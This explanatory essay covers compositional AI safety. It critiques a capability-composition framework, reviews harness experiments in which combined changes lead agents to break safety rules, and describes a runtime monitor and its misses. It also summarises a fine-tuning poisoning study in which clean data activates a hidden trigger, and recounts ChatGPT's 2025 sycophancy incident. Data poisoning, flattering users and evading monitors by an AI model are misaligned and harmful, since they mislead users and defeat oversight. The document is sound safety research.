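Spera also offers advice on which abilities to add to a system. The advice assumes diminishing returns, or submodularity, which means that an extra ability never extends a larger system's reach by more than it would a smaller one's. The three-ability example contradicts this assumption. If a system starts with nothing, adding only *u*₁ or only *u*₂ gives it one ability, but adding both gives it three, because having both also gives it *f*. Under diminishing returns, adding both could give it at most two. The main theorem depends on the increasing returns that joint prerequisites create.

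Because the claim is false, a practical guarantee based on it also fails. According to Spera, someone who keeps adding whichever single ability helps most will get at least 63% of the best possible gain. But suppose that *u*₁ and *u*₂ unlock 97 other abilities only when combined, while *w*₁ and *w*₂ each unlock one. Someone who may add two abilities and chooses the one that helps most each time will take *w*₁ and *w*₂ and gain 4 abilities, including those two, whereas *u*₁ and *u*₂ would have given them 99.

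Another theorem concerns minimal unsafe sets, which are unsafe sets that become safe if they lose any one member. In the proof's example, {*u*₁, *u*₂} is such a set. To check whether a given set is minimal, one can compute its closure to confirm that it's unsafe, then leave out each member in turn and compute the closure of the rest to confirm that it's safe. For a set of 20 abilities, this takes 21 quick calculations. Spera nevertheless claims that the problem is coNP-complete, which would make it one of a large family of problems with no known fast solution, and the Datalog paper repeats the claim. Spera's proof relies on the supposed difficulty of another problem, which is to check whether a set of points includes at least one from every group in a list and would miss a group if any point were removed. The same method solves that problem quickly too.

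Listing all the minimal unsafe sets is harder, because there can be so many. Suppose a forbidden result requires 20 conditions, and each condition has its own two abilities, either of which is enough to bring it about. If the conditions and the result also count as abilities, the system has 61 abilities, 41 rules and about 3.5 billion minimal unsafe sets.

A monitor can check each new team of agents without comparing it to this list, which Spera wants engineers to compute in advance. It can pool the team's abilities and compute a single closure, which takes negligible time for 61 abilities. This check is correct, and it is probably the most useful part of the framework.

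The theorem that Spera calls the paper's main product has a subtler fault. It defines a "safe audit surface", which is meant to map everything a system could safely acquire. The map includes a "near-miss frontier" of every ability that is the only missing prerequisite for some rule, and a list of the *k* missing abilities that would extend the system's reach the most. Spera claims that every safely acquirable ability is on the map or reachable from something on it. But when a system lacks two of a rule's prerequisites, the frontier includes neither, and if *k* other abilities offer larger gains, the list includes neither. The rule's result may then be missing from the map even though the system could safely acquire it.

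(Elsewhere in the paper, Spera describes the frontier as every ability that would extend the system's reach. Any missing ability would do so, if only by adding itself, so this describes a different and much larger set.)

The repair is straightforward. Spera's definition allows a system to acquire any ability directly, so an ability *g* is safely acquirable exactly when cl(*A* ∪ {*g*}) contains nothing forbidden. Acquiring other abilities first can't make an unsafe *g* safe, because a system that has *A* and reaches *g* also reaches everything in that closure. One closure for each missing ability gives a complete map, with about as much computation as Spera promised. The map goes out of date as soon as the system acquires a new ability. For example, a system with no abilities can safely add *u*₁ or *u*₂, but not both.

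In the last section on security, Spera considers how many rules an attacker would have to add to make a safe system unsafe. Spera calls this problem NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known fast solution. But as Spera defines it, the answer is always one, because the attacker can add a rule that leads directly from an ability the system already has to a forbidden one.

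### What engineers already knew

Spera claims the first formal proof of the main result "in the capability-composition setting". The qualification matters because the general problem is decades old. *The Design and Evaluation of INFOSEC Systems*, a US government paper on information security, called it "the composition problem".

In safety engineering, Leveson uses the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999, as an example of an accident in which no component failed. The most likely explanation is that the lander's legs produced a brief false touchdown signal as they unfolded, and the software responded by shutting down the engines while the lander was still some 40 metres up. Such signals were normal for the legs, and the software was following its instructions to shut down the engines at touchdown. In contract terms, the software assumed that a touchdown signal meant touchdown, but the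 legs did not guarantee it. Leveson concludes that engineers should start with the hazards of the whole system and work out from them what each part must and must not do.

Spera's theorem is a very small formal result related to this argument. The framework could not represent the lander's accident because it treats abilities as permanent and does not model time, so it cannot describe a signal that is misleading during the descent and correct a minute later.

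Computer security has a closer precedent. Noninterference requires that nothing the public can observe depends on what people do with secret information. McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, showed that systems can each satisfy a version of this requirement but violate it when connected.

Suppose two offices handle secret messages. At the end of each day, each office announces whether the total number of messages it sent and received was odd or even. Each also sends out a random number of dummy messages, so the public can't learn anything about the real number from one office's announcement alone. If the offices are then connected so that each sends its dummies to the other, both offices count every dummy, one as sent and the other as received. When no secret message arrives from outside, the two totals are equal and the announcements match.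 When a single secret message reaches one of the offices, the announcements differ, and the public can tell that a secret message arrived.

McLean's *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets* (1994) explains why the usual methods of composition don't cover such cases. An engineer can tell whether an aircraft left the taxiway by looking at a single run. Noninterference depends on which other runs were possible, because the public must be unable to rule out any secret input. A system that can behave in every possible way satisfies this. If an engineer narrows its behaviour so that it always copies each secret input to a public output, the narrower system does nothing that the original could not have done, but it reveals every secret input. Abadi and Lamport's general composition principle works for properties of single runs, so it does not apply directly to noninterference.

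"This team never reaches a forbidden ability" is a property of single runs, and engineers know how to compose properties of that kind. Spera's theorem therefore differs from McCullough's, although the two look alike. The property is lost because the framework checks each agent in isolation, before the agents work together.

### What contracts can still do

Assume-guarantee reasoning, the method behind the aircraft proof, can catch the failure before the two agents are connected. The charity's email agent might have this contract: if no message it receives contains a private record, then no email it sends does either. Before relying on that guarantee, the charity has to show that the records agent never passes on private records. It can't show this if the records agent is free to pass on whatever it reads, so the proof fails. Spera argues that the method can't prevent the failure because both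 agents behave correctly, but this overlooks the need to prove the email agent's assumption.

The charity can then narrow the interface between the agents. It might allow the records agent to pass on only totals, such as the number of donors in a town, or put a program between the agents that enforces rules about what information may go where. *Unsafe Only in Combination* tests something similar on tool-using agents. Its method uses joint rules to describe dangerous combinations, such as private data together with untrusted text and a way to send messages out, and alters tool calls that would complete such a combination. This reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 27% to about 1%.

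One contract that works within Spera's framework limits every agent to a set *K* of permitted abilities. *K* must contain nothing forbidden, and no rule may lead from abilities in *K* to one outside it. A team's combined abilities then also lie within *K*, so the team can never reach anything forbidden. This holds for any number of agents, including ones that join later, and nobody has to check the combinations. However, the agents lose some usefulness. In the three-ability example, *K* can contain *u*₁ or *u*₂ but not both, so the charity must decide which of the two to withhold permanently from every agent. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2026) argues for accepting such limits as part of the design, and for building systems from agents with restricted information and authority that interact only through explicit interfaces.

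The theorem shows that checking each agent alone is not enough to establish that they are safe together. Researchers in other fields have found similar extra conditions. *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (2026) studies teams of agents that reuse behaviour learned earlier, with each agent choosing its own actions. This is unsafe in general, but safe under two conditions. The agents' separate choices must combine into the best joint action, and each agent's stored estimates of how well a behaviour works must remain correct after its teammates change their behaviour. The second condition is an assumption about the agent's surroundings, and it is easy to forget because the estimates were accurate when the agent learned them.

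Security researchers responded to McCullough's result by looking for stricter properties and safer ways to connect systems. In *A hookup theorem for multilevel security*, McCullough (1990) described a stronger property, restrictiveness, which any connected group of systems has if every member has it. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that noninterference survives if there is no feedback, meaning that no system's output returns to it through another system. The two offices have feedback because each sends dummies to the other. Zakinthinos and Lee also showed how to connect systems so that noninterference survives despite feedback.

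McLean worked out which of these properties still hold when systems are connected in different ways. The strictest, separability, requires secret and public activity to be completely independent. It holds under both one-way connections and feedback, but few useful systems could meet it. The version of noninterference that McCullough studied holds under one-way connections, but with feedback the outcome depends on the details of the systems. More recently, Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, show that running two systems side by side also breaks the condition that several practical programming tools enforce.

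Some properties come with simple arithmetic. Differential privacy is a standard for publishing statistics without revealing much about any one person. A program *M* that adds random noise to its answers is ε-differentially private if

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

for every set of possible outputs *S* and every two databases *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's record. With ε at 0.1, for example, adding or removing Anna's record can make any result at most about 10% likelier. If the charity publishes two statistics, with independent noise and privacy losses ε₁ and ε₂, the probabilities multiply. The combined factor is at most e^ε₁ × e^ε₂, or e^(ε₁ + ε₂), so the losses add up. Twenty statistics with a loss of 0.1 each have a total loss of at most 2, which allows Anna's record to make a combined result up to 7.4 times likelier.

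Even when losses add up, two programs can be acceptable separately but unacceptable together, like Spera's two agents. If the charity sets a limit of 1, this may happen with two programs that each have a loss of 0.6. The charity can foresee this from the two numbers, without examining the programs again.

The sum is valid only if each statistic has independent noise. Suppose the charity publishes the number of its donors, then the number excluding Anna, and adds the same random noise to both. Anyone can subtract one figure from the other and find out whether Anna gave.

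## Experiments on changes that are safe singly and unsafe combined

Spera proves that safe parts can make an unsafe whole, but the proof doesn't establish how often this happens in real systems. Agents that change as they work are good subjects for studying this, because each change can pass a check when it is made but may not interact with the others until much later.

### How an agent changes after its tests

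Suppose the charity lets its agent learn from experience. After a month of thank-you emails, the agent has saved notes about donors who prefer letters, its instructions have grown by a page, and it has a new tool for finding addresses. The model has not changed. The changes are all in the harness, which *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines as everything other than the model that connects it to the world.

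*Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* divides the harness into memory, prompts and skills (standing instructions and reusable procedures), and tools. Programs can now revise all of these automatically. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes a cycle in which the agent carries out a task and receives feedback, a program proposes changes and selects one, and that change stays in the harness for later tasks. Any safety check usually happens during selection. It covers either the new change alone or the whole harness on a limited set of tasks.

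A simple example shows what such checks can miss. Suppose a rule gives everyone in an authorised group access to every bank account on a list. One change to the agent's instructions adds Bob to the group, and one change to its memory adds a new account to the list. Either change alone is harmless, but together they give Bob access to the new account. The access rule is a joint rule with two prerequisites, as in Spera's theorem.

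### Finding pairs and triples that fail

To test whether such failures arise without an attacker, the researchers built an agent on Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from 2025. They generated the changes with published methods, one each for memory, prompts, skills and tools. They then paired changes to different kinds of component and ran the agent on the same request with neither change, with each one alone, and with both.

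They kept a combination only if the first three runs were safe and each change alone left the agent able to do its task. If the agent then broke a safety rule with both changes, they examined its tool calls and their effects for evidence that the two changes had together caused the violation. For triples, they ran all eight configurations and counted a failure with all three changes only if the other seven configurations were acceptable.

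| Test environment | Size | Combinations run | Passed all smaller checks | Failed together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking) | Pairs | 600 | 157 | 22 (14.0%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | Pairs | 182 | 11 | 2 (18.2%) |
| Agent Security Bench | Pairs | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) |
| AgentDojo (banking) | Triples | 540 | 138 | 15 (10.9%) |
| Agent Security Bench | Triples | 681 | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

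Checking the changes separately was still useful because it eliminated 443 of the 600 pairs in the banking environment. In those pairs, the agent was already unsafe with one change or none, or a change stopped it from doing its task.

### How far the researchers constructed these failures

The researchers wrote no malicious changes and fixed the list of pairs before seeing which would fail, but they chose a narrow setting. Each of the 600 banking pairs combines the same new tool with either the one memory change or one of nine prompt changes, tested on one of 60 variants of a request to calculate a refund. The 14% rate therefore describes ten pairs of changes tried on similar requests, and it might have been very different with another tool. The 18% rate is based on 11 cases, too few to estimate a rate with any precision.

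Agent Security Bench is broader, with 47 ordinary tasks for ten agents in fields such as law, medicine and finance. For these experiments, the researchers gave each agent a tool that could do something consequential, such as shut down a system, and excluded tasks that might have authorised its use. The tools came from the benchmark's collection for simulated attacks, but the researchers left out the attackers' instructions. They added an unnecessary and dangerous tool every time, whereas a company might add one by accident.

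Some of the failures may also be due to chance, since the paper does not report repeating any configuration. If a new tool leads to a violation in one run out of 65, whatever else is in the harness, it will nearly always pass its own check and then fail in about 1.5% of the joint runs, which is the rate on Agent Security Bench. Examining the tool calls should remove some of these false interactions, but it can't show what the tool would have done alone on another attempt.

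The paper gives good evidence that such failures can arise from ordinary methods of improving an agent, but it does not estimate how common they are in deployed systems.

### What the monitor catches and misses

The researchers also built a runtime monitor, which uses a hypergraph to record combinations of components that might interact. When a change arrives, a program searches the nearby part of the hypergraph and proposes new combinations, and a smaller language model discards the implausible ones. While the agent works, once every member of a recorded combination is involved in the same decision, the monitor checks the agent's next action and blocks it if it is unsafe.

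They compared this with checking every action and with two earlier methods, SHE and HarnessLens. SHE re-tests the whole harness after a change, while HarnessLens tests only changes that seem likely to affect behaviour. The ranges below are for pairs of changes across the three test environments.

| Safeguard | Failures left, of 43 | Added time per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every action | 1 | 81–140 seconds | 45–63% |
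| Interaction monitor | 3 | 20–33 seconds | 55–63% |
| SHE | 12 | 77–138 seconds | 45–61% |
| HarnessLens | 14 | 17–34 seconds | 36–53% |

The monitor caught 40 of the 43 failures while checking between a fifth and a third of the agent's actions. It can miss a failure when the combination of changes that causes it is not in the hypergraph. In the banking environment, the monitor missed four failures when the program searched two steps from each change, and two when it searched three steps. Searching four steps caught no more failures but raised the share of actions checked from 34% to 48%.

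The monitor can also recognise a combination but misjudge the action. One failure got through even with every action checked, so a complete hypergraph would not have guaranteed safety.

These results are probably better than a company or charity could expect, because the monitor judged actions by each benchmark's own safety criteria, the same criteria used to score it. In practice, an organization would have to write down what its agent must never do, and the monitor would enforce only that. It is also unclear how much the monitor reduces the agent's usefulness. The agent could still do its task after either change alone, but with both changes and the monitor it completed only 55% to 63% of tasks. The paper gives no figure for the same pairs without a monitor, so either the monitor or the combination of changes could be the cause.

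### Clean data that brings out a hidden fault

Training data can interact in a similar way. Developers often fine-tune a model, which means they train it further on a smaller set of examples, and they may screen each batch before adding it. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows that a batch with little effect on its own can create a hidden fault once developers add clean data to it.

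Clarke and colleagues' "poisoned" examples were associated with an unwanted trait and shared an incidental feature, the trigger. Their clean examples involved the same kind of task but had neither the trait nor the trigger. They trained some models on the poisoned examples alone and others on a mixture of both, then asked the models unrelated questions with and without the trigger.

In one experiment the trait was answering in German, and the training examples were lists of numbers with no German in them. A model trained only on the poisoned lists never answered in German. When enough clean lists were added, it did so for 72% of questions that contained the trigger and for none of the others. Adding more clean data made the fault stronger, but training for longer on the poisoned lists alone did not.

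The likely explanation is that two possible causes are hard to tell apart when they always occur together. Suppose Anna always drinks red wine at a certain restaurant and gets a headache each time. She may well blame the restaurant. If she then eats there many times without wine and feels fine, she will blame the wine. In the poisoned data, the task and the trigger always occur together, and the model tends to link the trait to the task. It therefore shows little of the trait in ordinary conversation, where the task is absent. The clean examples show the task without the trait, so the model links the trait to the trigger instead.

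The effect on harmful behaviour was smaller. Before fine-tuning, 4.3% of a model's answers were misaligned (they expressed harmful aims or gave harmful advice). With the trigger present, the rate was 6.7% after training on poisoned examples alone and 15.7% when clean data was added. Without the trigger, the rate stayed close to the original 4.3%, so an evaluation that never used the trigger would have missed the difference.

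This fault could also arise without an attacker. The trigger in the misalignment experiment was an "inoculation prompt", an instruction developers add to examples of bad behaviour so that the model learns to behave badly only on request. If the rest of the training data consists of similar tasks without that instruction, the contrast may strengthen the behaviour the developers wanted to contain.

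How far this applies to the largest models is unknown. Clarke and colleagues made the poisoned datasets themselves, worked mainly with two small language models, and did not test the initial training of a model. With enough poison, one of the two models also learned to answer in German even without clean data. But the experiments show that "this batch is harmless" is an incomplete guarantee unless, like any contract, it includes an assumption about the surroundings, in this case the rest of the training data.

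### Combining separate models

The parts can belong to different systems. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, found that people can misuse models in combination even when each model is safe on its own. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, found that checks on single requests often miss this kind of misuse, and that defences which consider a user's requests together are more promising. In tests by Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, the better monitors were fairly good at telling ordinary work from misuse split into harmless-looking parts, but all of them were poor at identifying when the misuse became harmful.

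### Testing combinations without testing them all

The number of possible combinations grows too quickly for a team to test them all for safety before release. Twenty components form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples. If each component can be on or off, there are 1,048,576 (2²⁰) possible configurations. At one minute per test, the pairs take about three hours, the triples 19 hours, and all the configurations about two years.

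Software engineers partly solve this problem with interaction testing, also called combinatorial testing. With 20 components, a single test that turns some on and leaves others off covers one setting of each of the 190 pairs. A covering array is a set of tests chosen so that every pair appears in all four of its settings: both on, both off, and each one on alone. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) gives a formula showing that eight tests are enough for 20 components.

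The method also works for larger combinations. For ten components, the smallest possible arrays have 6 tests for pairs, 12 for triples and 24 for groups of four. Testing every combination would take 1,024 tests.

A small array also shows what the method can miss. These four tests cover every setting of every pair among three changes to an agent:

| Test | Memory change | Prompt change | New tool |
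|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off |

No test has all three changes on, so this array would have missed each of the 18 three-way failures in the harness experiments. Swapping "on" and "off" throughout gives an array that includes a test with all three on. But with 20 components, covering every setting of every triple takes at least 16 tests, so eight tests always miss some settings.

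Engineers accept such gaps because most faults in ordinary software involve few factors. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describe a NASA database application in which 67% of failures were each triggered by a single factor. Tests of all pairs would have caught 93%, and tests of all triples 98%. In the other software they discuss, no failure needed more than six factors. They still warn that testing pairs may miss 10% to 40% of bugs or more, and NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* does not guarantee that testing larger combinations will find every defect.

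Tests can miss failures for reasons unrelated to how many changes are combined. A covering array includes only the factors and values that somebody listed. A test may switch on two changes but set a task that never uses them together. Testers must also be able to recognise a wrong result, which is harder for an agent's email than for a calculation. And if a test with ten changes switched on fails, they still have to work out which of the ten were responsible.

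### Whether the rule of few factors holds for AI models

A pattern found in ordinary software may not hold for neural networks. Wan and Wang (2026) tested for it in *M³-Test*, using models that answer questions about pictures. They altered each picture in 20 ways (five kinds of change, such as blur, at four strengths) and each question in 20 ways, such as adding typing errors. They ran all 400 combinations for 1,500 questions.

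Of the questions that the two Qwen models, out of four models in total, answered correctly after each change alone, 26% to 29% failed under at least one combination. In one example, slightly blurring the picture or slightly garbling the question left the answer "black" unchanged, but doing both changed it to "brown". The model still answered this question correctly under all 25 combinations of the strongest changes, so testing only the worst cases would not have exposed the problem.

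Pairwise covering arrays of 25 tests each found only 53% to 57% of the vulnerable questions. The arrays treated the kind and strength of the two changes as four separate factors. A failure that requires a certain blur and a certain misspelling, each at a certain strength, therefore involves all four factors, even though the tester made only two changes. How much a covering array guarantees thus depends on how the tester divides the system into factors. Trying the strongest combinations first found 65% to 68% of the vulnerable questions. The best method, which began with combinations that had caused trouble for other models, found about 80%.

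Wan and Wang also reran their failing cases, a check missing from the harness experiments. About 90% failed again, while fewer than 1% of comparable passing cases changed result, so chance explains few of the failures. But these failures were wrong answers to harmless questions, and nobody knows whether safety violations follow the same pattern.

### Failures in ordinary use

The picture experiment also shows that a low failure rate across combinations can hide failures on many questions. Among the questions that had passed every single-change test, fewer than 0.6% of the combinations failed, but more than a quarter of the questions had at least one failure. Similarly, if the 1.5% rate from Agent Security Bench applied to an agent with 20 changes, about three of its 190 pairs would be unsafe for a given request. But no evidence supports using that rate for other agents, and real changes are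 rarely all active at once.

None of these experiments counts failures in agents that companies run. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) comes a little closer to normal use, because its agents accumulated experience from harmless tasks. They became less safe when they applied that experience to high-stakes tasks, although the underlying models had not changed. The study attributes this to the content of the experience, from which the agents learned how to complete tasks but not when to refrain. It did not isolate pairs of memories, so the harm may come from a general shift towards action rather than from any particular combination of memories.

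Evidence from released products has to come from incidents such as the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, in which several changes appear to have combined badly.

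## The ChatGPT update withdrawn in April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that its answers pleased users at the expense of honesty or usefulness. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a newspaper investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

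By Sunday, OpenAI's staff could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began to restore an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account that OpenAI published the same week.

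### How the update passed its checks

OpenAI updates a model by training it further. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct, others whether it is safe or users like it, and the weight of each signal shapes how the model behaves. Staff test many small changes to this process separately, then combine them in one model and evaluate that model for release.

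The April update combined changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

OpenAI therefore checked the whole as well as the parts. The combined model went through four kinds of check:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, conversation, personality | Generally good |
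| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| A/B test (a trial on a small share of users) | Ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users preferred it and came back more often |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model feels in conversation | Some testers said it felt slightly off |

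The two accounts differ on how clear the experts' warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy. Either way, OpenAI had to choose between a few people's impressions and good test results. It released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

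### Whether the combination was to blame

OpenAI's early assessment was that each change "had looked beneficial individually" but may have helped cause the sycophancy when combined with the others. It believed the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs-up signal probably made this worse, since people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them.

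For example, suppose the original signals score a candid answer 3 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the scores by 1.2 points in favour of flattery. The candid answer still leads by 1.8 points after one change and by 0.6 after any two. After all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.6, and training teaches the model to flatter. A team that checked only whether the candid answer still scored higher would approve each change alone and every pair.

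In this example, the team could have predicted the problem by recording the size of each shift, because three shifts of 1.2 add up to more than 3. Effects that add up, like the privacy losses from publishing several statistics, are fairly easy to manage. Bob's access to the new bank account was harder to predict, because neither change alone had an effect that could be added. OpenAI's description suggests that the effects of its changes added up, but neither of its accounts gives measurements for the separate changes.

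Without those measurements, we can't be certain that the combination was to blame. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler explanation, that staff had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. If that change alone would have made the model sycophantic, the fault lay in one part, and OpenAI missed it when testing that part separately. The harness experiments addressed this uncertainty by testing each change alone.

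Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence of a broad effect. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025) provides some evidence from other models. It used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and found the largest increases in excessive agreement when models had a stored profile of the user (45% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro). A sycophancy test on a model without memory may therefore understate how sycophantic the finished product will be.

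### What the checks did not measure

Whatever the cause, a sycophancy test of the finished model could have caught the fault. OpenAI's release process included no such test, although the company's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, and OpenAI researchers were working on related problems.

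The A/B test wrongly favoured the updated model. OpenAI had both trained and judged the model partly on thumbs-up ratings, and a model trained to win approval tends to do well on a test of approval, whether or not its answers have improved. A larger trial would only have measured the approval more precisely. The rule of three for clean test runs has the same limitation, because it works only if somebody recognises failures, and in this trial a flattering answer that the user enjoyed counted as a success.

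### The case for learning from release

OpenAI uses the term "iterative deployment" for releasing systems in steps and learning from how people use them. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* bases this policy on the view that AI progress is continuous, so each system resembles the next one and developers can learn how to make the next one safe by watching the current one in use. If artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people at most work, instead arrived in a sudden jump, developers could prepare only by treating weaker systems with exaggerated caution, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it at first withheld its language model GPT-2. The company adds that nobody can predict every problem from theory.

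OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that a gradual transition lets people work out what they want "while the stakes are relatively low". In *Our principles*, OpenAI's current statement, its chief executive, Altman (2026), expects the behaviour of AI systems to become harder to predict and commits the company to "deploying systems iteratively". He now considers the fears about GPT-2 misplaced, but says that iterative deployment is not OpenAI's only safety strategy. He expects periods when the company will have to solve serious safety problems with governments and other developers before going further.

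The GPT-4o incident gives this argument some support. After two days of public use, OpenAI was convinced that the model had a fault its evaluations had missed. The company also says it learned how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year earlier. Developers can now use those lessons when training much more powerful models.

This kind of harm was foreseeable, though. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a researcher described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021. OpenAI's staff had been debating emotional dependence on chatbots since 2020, when the app Replika was using the company's technology to provide artificial friends. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, said some harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen", referring to the risks of training chatbots to keep people coming back.

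### Objections to correcting after release

Restoring an old model cannot undo harm that people have already suffered. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized, and three died. The investigation does not attribute these cases to the April update, and a crisis during a conversation may have other causes.

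A company also learns from a release only about the harms it can detect. Users noticed the flattery at once and complained publicly, but someone who is losing touch with reality is much less likely to report it as a product fault. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. One of the first warnings came by chance in March, when Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had.

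A correction may also leave the cause in place. OpenAI replaced the April version with one from late March, but Altman had said "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them. The company kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. In August, OpenAI made a less validating model, GPT-5, the default. By October the head of ChatGPT was warning employees that the safer version was not connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The commercial reason to please users remained, although none of this means that OpenAI went back to rewarding flattery.

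Stakes that look low in one conversation can be high in total. With 500 million weekly users, a fault that seriously harms one in 100,000 harms 5,000 people.

OpenAI could withdraw its update because the model ran on the company's own computers. A developer can't do this once copies of a model have spread, as happened with Meta's LLaMA, a case David Janků uses in a paper for the Centre for Future Generations. *Why we should regulate AI before development* also warns that some dangerous abilities may appear only in use, and that an advanced model might recognise a test and behave differently during it. Like OpenAI, Janků thinks testing before release misses things, but he draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that governments should decide which systems are too dangerous to build. This avoids relying on late corrections, but it requires even more foresight than testing does, since regulators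 would have to judge systems that do not exist yet.

OpenAI accepts part of the objection. It says the risks of some future models may be unacceptable, and that it might then test them in secure settings or release them only to trusted users. The remaining disagreement is largely about who decides when the stakes are no longer low, and on what evidence. OpenAI made such a decision itself in April 2025, under commercial pressure and with a measure of success that favoured release.

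### The Collingridge dilemma and the limits of foresight

Both sides of this argument face the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much else depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

ChatGPT went through a small version of this problem within a few months. During training, developers can easily change the weight of a reward signal, but they can't be sure what effects the change will have. The effects of the April update became clear after its release, and OpenAI undid it in a day. People's attachment to the model was harder to reverse. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, some users complained that the new model was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend, and OpenAI later let customers choose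 a friendlier personality.

One way to ease the dilemma is to improve foresight. Lazar (2025), in *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, concedes that people have often predicted the effects of technology badly. Some predicted that online recommendations would inevitably trap everyone in filter bubbles, and others predicted that AI-generated content would destroy democratic institutions on its own. Lazar thinks such forecasts fail because forecasters infer effects from the technology alone and ignore the people and institutions that will use it.

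Lazar's alternative is to stay within a "technological horizon", meaning the futures that people can understand reasonably well from what they already know about AI and society. Within it, they should ask which features of a plausible next system would make particular harms or benefits more likely, given existing companies, laws and habits, rather than try to predict how everything will turn out. According to Lazar, this is most worthwhile when progress is fast, research reaches the public quickly, possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and somebody can still influence the design.

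Lazar cites as a success the researchers who warned early that automated decisions could discriminate against minorities, and credits them with keeping the damage below what many feared. This is plausible but hard to prove, because an averted harm looks much the same afterwards as one that was never likely. Altman's verdict on GPT-2 is hard to prove for the same reason, since the initial caution may have done some good.

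GPT-4o's sycophancy was well within this horizon. OpenAI knew that it was training the model on users' approval and tracking how often people came back, and that some people became attached to chatbots. That was enough to conclude that a sycophancy test was worth running, without predicting how many users would come to harm. Lazar suspects that even AI capable of transforming every part of society is within the horizon, because it will probably resemble current systems. Lazar acknowledges that this claim is much more speculative, and people who expect a sharp break with current systems will reject it.

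### What OpenAI changed, and how sycophantic models are now

After the incident, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block releases over behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability. It said it would do so on expert judgement alone if necessary, even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to announce small updates along with their known limitations, and in some cases to let volunteers try a model first. OpenAI also changed its training. The system card for GPT-5, the company's published safety report on that model, describes a reward signal aimed at reducing sycophancy, according to *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026).

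These steps probably helped. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, found that ChatGPT was less sycophantic and reinforced delusions less with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, although the newer models still showed substantial levels of harmful behaviour.

Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated 50 well-known experiments on 20 models released up to September 2026. Six of the eleven findings about sycophancy and deception had largely disappeared. In particular, newer models are much less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it. But their tendency to praise whatever the user prefers was stronger than in the original study. A test that only checks whether a model sticks to the facts could miss this kind of sycophancy.

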